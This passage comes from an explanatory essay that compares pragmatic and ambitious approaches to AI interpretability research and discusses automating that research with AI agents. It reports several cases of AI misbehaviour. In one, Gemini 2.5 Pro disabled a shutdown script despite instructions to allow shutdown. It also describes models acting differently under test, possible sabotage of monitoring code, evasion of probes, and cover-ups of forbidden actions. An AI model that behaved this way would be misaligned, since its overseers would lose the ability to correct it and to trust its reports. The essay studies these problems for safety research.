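DeepMind's team shares much of this disappointment but still thinks that people who know how to work with a model's internals can make AI safer. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team proposes that these researchers choose problems by working backwards from the goal of making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. They first pick a "North Star", a smaller goal that would be a real step towards that outcome. Since the North Star usually concerns future models, they also need a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that shows whether they are getting closer to it.

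For example, developers will want to know whether future models are aligned. A suitable North Star is to stop models from behaving differently during tests. The proxy task is to try to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it. A proxy task is good only if success would convince the researchers that they had made progress towards the North Star.

Proxy tasks can also test understanding. Two researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with its base model, and found that the largest differences were at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the model backtracks with "Wait". They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at judging when to. So they let the base model write the text, used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack, and triggered the backtracking with a steering vector. This recovered a substantial part of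 the reasoning model's performance, so their guess was probably not badly wrong.

The team's other main rule is to try simple methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that requesting the next problem would lead to its shutdown. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, without needing to look at its activations, and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time. Reading a model's reasoning may not work for long if models write down less of it.

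The team bases this approach on two stated premises, that the priority is to make AGI go well and that research should pay off within about ten years. It gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. It would want frequent tests even if AGI were 20 years away, because it believes that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps that people can check. The team claims that an additional researcher would probably achieve more on practical problems, but it does not say that ambitious work should stop. It thinks ambitious projects should also have to show results on tasks instead of lower reconstruction errors.

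In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after the essay appeared, Nanda gives an example of a job that doesn't need full understanding. Suppose a model puts a serious security flaw into code that monitors other AI systems. The model may have been confused, or it may have been sabotaging the code, and other people are unlikely to act unless someone can make a rigorous case for which it was. Nanda thinks interpretability researchers are well placed to make that case.

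*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of DeepMind's essay, objects that the team never explains how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking its North Star. The team tells researchers to look for weaknesses in their proxies, but doesn't say when, or who should do it. In the Sonnet 4.5 work, several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, yet they didn't produce the misbehaviour that another vector revealed. A team whose proxy task was to stop such mentions would have declared success too early.

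### From print statements to a debugger

Leo Gao of OpenAI, first author of the SAE study on GPT-4, defended the older goal that same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he wrote in a personal capacity. He compares the pragmatic approach to fixing a program by adding lines that print values. Each run reveals only a little, so the programmer can easily form a wrong picture. With a debugger, she can stop the program and inspect everything, and she often discovers that several of her assumptions were false. Gao expects full mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming.

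His other argument is that knowledge of mechanisms is more likely to apply to future models. Suppose developers add some training data and their model stops lying in tests. It may have learned to report whatever it represents as true, or it may have learned to recognise the tests and be honest in them. A larger model trained in the same way would probably stay honest in the first case, but in the second it might start lying in situations that didn't resemble the tests. Because the test scores would be identical in both cases, the developers can't tell which one they are in from a correlation between the new data and honest answers. If they knew the mechanism, they would know what the fix depends on and which changes to the next model might break it.

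Some evidence suggests that mechanisms transfer between networks. Chris Potts, the Stanford critic of Cammarata's essay, notes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery of induction heads in transformers led to better state space models, which are a different type of network. But mechanisms can differ even between networks that learn the same task. The best account of the small networks that combine shuffles of five objects fitted only about half of them. Gao's argument depends on mechanisms being general, and researchers can't assume that the ones they find in a particular model will be.

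A commenter on Gao's post asked what "full understanding" would mean, arguing that no human could keep enough detail in mind to answer any question about a large model. Someone who looked up the relevant part for each question would still need the rest of the model to prove that nothing there would change the answer. If good evidence is enough and proof isn't required, the commenter saw little reason to call the aim ambitious instead of pragmatic. The commenter still wanted the research to continue, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to very different AI systems. A mathematician suggested that researchers might find a valid explanation for each kind of input but no single explanation that holds for all of them.

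Another commenter thought pragmatic methods can only be so useful, because training or selecting models against a probe's score can produce models that evade the probe. Someone who understood why the score was high could correct the cause, and would have less need to train or select against the score. This is a good reason to want deeper understanding, though it doesn't make that understanding easier to get.

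### Models trained to be sparse

Gao's main evidence that ambitious work is making progress comes from small transformers that his team trained with nearly all the connections between components set to zero, rather than from explaining an existing network. Each component can affect only a few others, so there is much less to trace.

Gao compares the results with the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John. That circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels (individual numbers) each, so it has over 24 × 64 = 1,536 channels, not counting the MLPs. In the sparse models, about six channels and neurons were enough to explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Gao writes that a person can often fully understand such a circuit in a day.

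The sparse circuits also passed a slightly harder test. Researchers can test a circuit by replacing the activity of the rest of the model with its average. If they average over sentences like those in the task, the averages still carry whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, and the circuit doesn't have to compute it. Gao's team averaged over the whole training text, so the circuit had to compute more of what the task requires.

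These results show that a transformer can carry out simple tasks in a way people can follow. They are much weaker evidence about existing models, which weren't trained to be interpretable. Even within the sparse models, parts the team picked at random were usually much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Gao accepts that the method itself can't scale to frontier models, and DeepMind's team sees no sign that similar techniques will become efficient enough to use on them. Gao hopes that a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, would reveal recurring patterns that make it easier to build an interpretable GPT-2. He also suggests linking a sparse model to an ordinary one to explain how the ordinary model handles a narrow range of inputs.

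Gao agrees with DeepMind that researchers need measurable feedback, but he would measure the quality of explanations. One of his tests replaces activations with values predicted from written descriptions, as Tigges and colleagues have since done for individual neurons. Another, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with ones from other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right. Segerie cites a study that used causal scrubbing on a two-layer model. After four revisions, the researchers' explanation recovered 86% of the loss, and they did not expect to find an explanation that was fully specific or that a person could fully understand.

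Every existing interpretability method scores zero on the strictest measures the field can devise. Gao concludes that researchers have plenty of room to measure progress and should use weaker tests for now. But the zeros also mean that researchers can't yet tell from rising scores on the weaker tests how far away full understanding is.

### Discoveries that nobody planned

Research built around near-term tasks may miss discoveries that nobody could have set as a target. Gao thinks open-ended exploration produces a disproportionate share of breakthroughs, and some of the best evidence for this appears in DeepMind's own essay. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment began because Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for confirming a result at the end but not for guiding the work.

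Another project that Lindsey supervised started from the question "What is the Assistant?", where the Assistant is the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before finding that the direction along which their data varied most seemed to measure how much the model was acting as the Assistant. This gave them their first testable question, which was whether holding the model high on that direction would make it harder to jailbreak without making it less capable.

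DeepMind's team does allow for curiosity, but advises researchers to explore for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then look for an objective test of what they have found. It advises extending the period no more than once. Following that rule strictly could have ended the Assistant project before it produced anything. The team replies that Lindsey's group can work under looser rules than most researchers because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to discover by chance. The DeepMind team's own early work on SAEs is an example of exploration that went on too long.

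Potts gives more examples of basic research that paid off. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for examining image networks to design a network that set a record. More recently, the discovery of register tokens improved image transformers. Both made models more capable, and Segerie counts such improvements as a possible harm of interpretability. The examples are good evidence that research driven by curiosity can produce useful results, but not that the results will make AI safer.

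### Anthropic's change of direction

Lindsey says Anthropic turned towards work that could affect safety within 18 months because the models and their behaviour had changed. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, people will need to catch more problems by examining activations. AI systems have also attacked real organisations and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

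The team now monitors for misbehaviour that models don't put into words and looks for the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment. *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (新浪网, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the update, reports that Anthropic does not yet consider its internal monitoring reliable enough to be a main line of defence, though it can catch problems that other monitors miss.

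Anthropic still does basic research on model cognition and on how models generalise from their training, but at more than one level of detail, so the work doesn't have to start from the smallest components. The recent studies it lists include the one on the global workspace and another on emotion concepts, which looks for what lies behind the apparent emotions of language models. The workspace study has already produced a practical tool, the J-lens. Anthropic's position is thus closer to DeepMind's than to Gao's, but it leaves more room than DeepMind's for questions that have no immediate use.

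Researchers can also tell whether a near-term programme has failed. By mid-2028, it should be clear whether the tools Anthropic is now developing have caught misbehaviour in ordinary models that people reading the models' text would have missed.

### Handing the work to AI agents

Large numbers of AI agents may be able to reach full understanding even if people can't. Much of the work is describing components, proposing explanations and testing them with interventions, and agents can already do some of each. According to Sina (新浪网), Anthropic's research agents have made early progress in locating components connected with alignment problems.

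If the agents could be less capable than the model they study, people could use older models that they have more reason to trust. tsogt's LessWrong post *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* argues that weaker models can interpret larger ones. The argument relies on the platonic representation hypothesis, according to which different models come to represent the world in similar ways as they improve. If that is right, a weaker model might recognise much of what a stronger one represents, but it might still miss the concepts that make the stronger model more capable.

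How fast people can check the agents' work may matter more than how fast the agents work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

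Suppose that a full explanation of some model would take ten years at the present rate, and that people have to do 20% of the work themselves because it consists of checking. If agents do the other 80% ten times faster, the project takes

10 × (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) = 2.8 years

Suppose a project would take ten years without agents, and a fifth of the work is checking that people must do. Even infinitely fast agents could only shorten it to two years. If checking made up half of the work, the project would take at least five years. To go faster, people would have to let agents check each other or use tests that need little human judgement, such as whether an explanation correctly predicts the effect of a new intervention.

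That raises the problem of trust, because an agent might produce a convincing explanation that is wrong, or a misaligned agent might deliberately leave something out. If only other AI systems can follow the explanation, people would be relying on those systems instead of understanding the model themselves. Segerie also worried that an automated process that succeeded in reverse-engineering a powerful model could help to build a stronger one.

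### What would change people's minds

How soon powerful AI arrives matters to everyone in this dispute. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* presents the issue as whether people can build understandable AI before widely deploying superintelligent models, and says they can. One of Gao's defenders in the comments considered a research agenda promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. For someone who expects AGI in three years, a ten-year project is useful only if AI agents can shorten it drastically. The pragmatists' main reason for preferring short projects would be weaker if researchers showed that automated explanations of small models pass strict tests and that the human time needed falls quickly.

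People also disagree about whether partial understanding accumulates. Gao expects each explained model to make the next one easier to explain. If he is right, patterns that researchers find in small models should recur in large ones. His view would be heavily undermined if, after several more years and with the help of capable agents, researchers could still completely explain only toy tasks while the models that people use kept growing. A compact explanation would count against Hendrycks and Hiscott's view if it correctly predicted how a large model behaves in rare situations, including ones that nobody had used to find the explanation.

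DeepMind's approach would look worse if fixes that did well on proxy tasks kept failing on the next generation of models while fixes based on a known mechanism kept working. Researchers could test this by applying both kinds of fix to a series of increasingly capable models. Segerie's claim is easier to test now. It would be wrong if teams using internal methods regularly found serious problems in ordinary models that other teams had missed using only prompts, training data and written reasoning. Both teams must have the same time and money, since AuditBench showed how much a tool's setup can matter.

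People who agree on all of this could still disagree about how to spend money and time, because the value of ambitious research depends on what it displaces. A safety researcher who spends five years on circuits can't spend them on monitors or better tests, and Segerie thought conceptual work on deception was more urgent than interpretability. But some of the money would probably not go to safety research otherwise. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on readable neurons. If a company pays for basic interpretability research in the hope of building better products, cutting that research would free few resources for safety.

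The positions also differ less on what the next researcher should do than on what the whole field should do. DeepMind's team calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several", and one commenter on Gao's post was glad that OpenAI and DeepMind were trying different approaches. Someone could accept DeepMind's advice about where most new researchers should go and still want Gao's team to carry on. That position becomes harder to hold if every large team follows the advice, because nobody would be left to find out whether the ambitious approach works.
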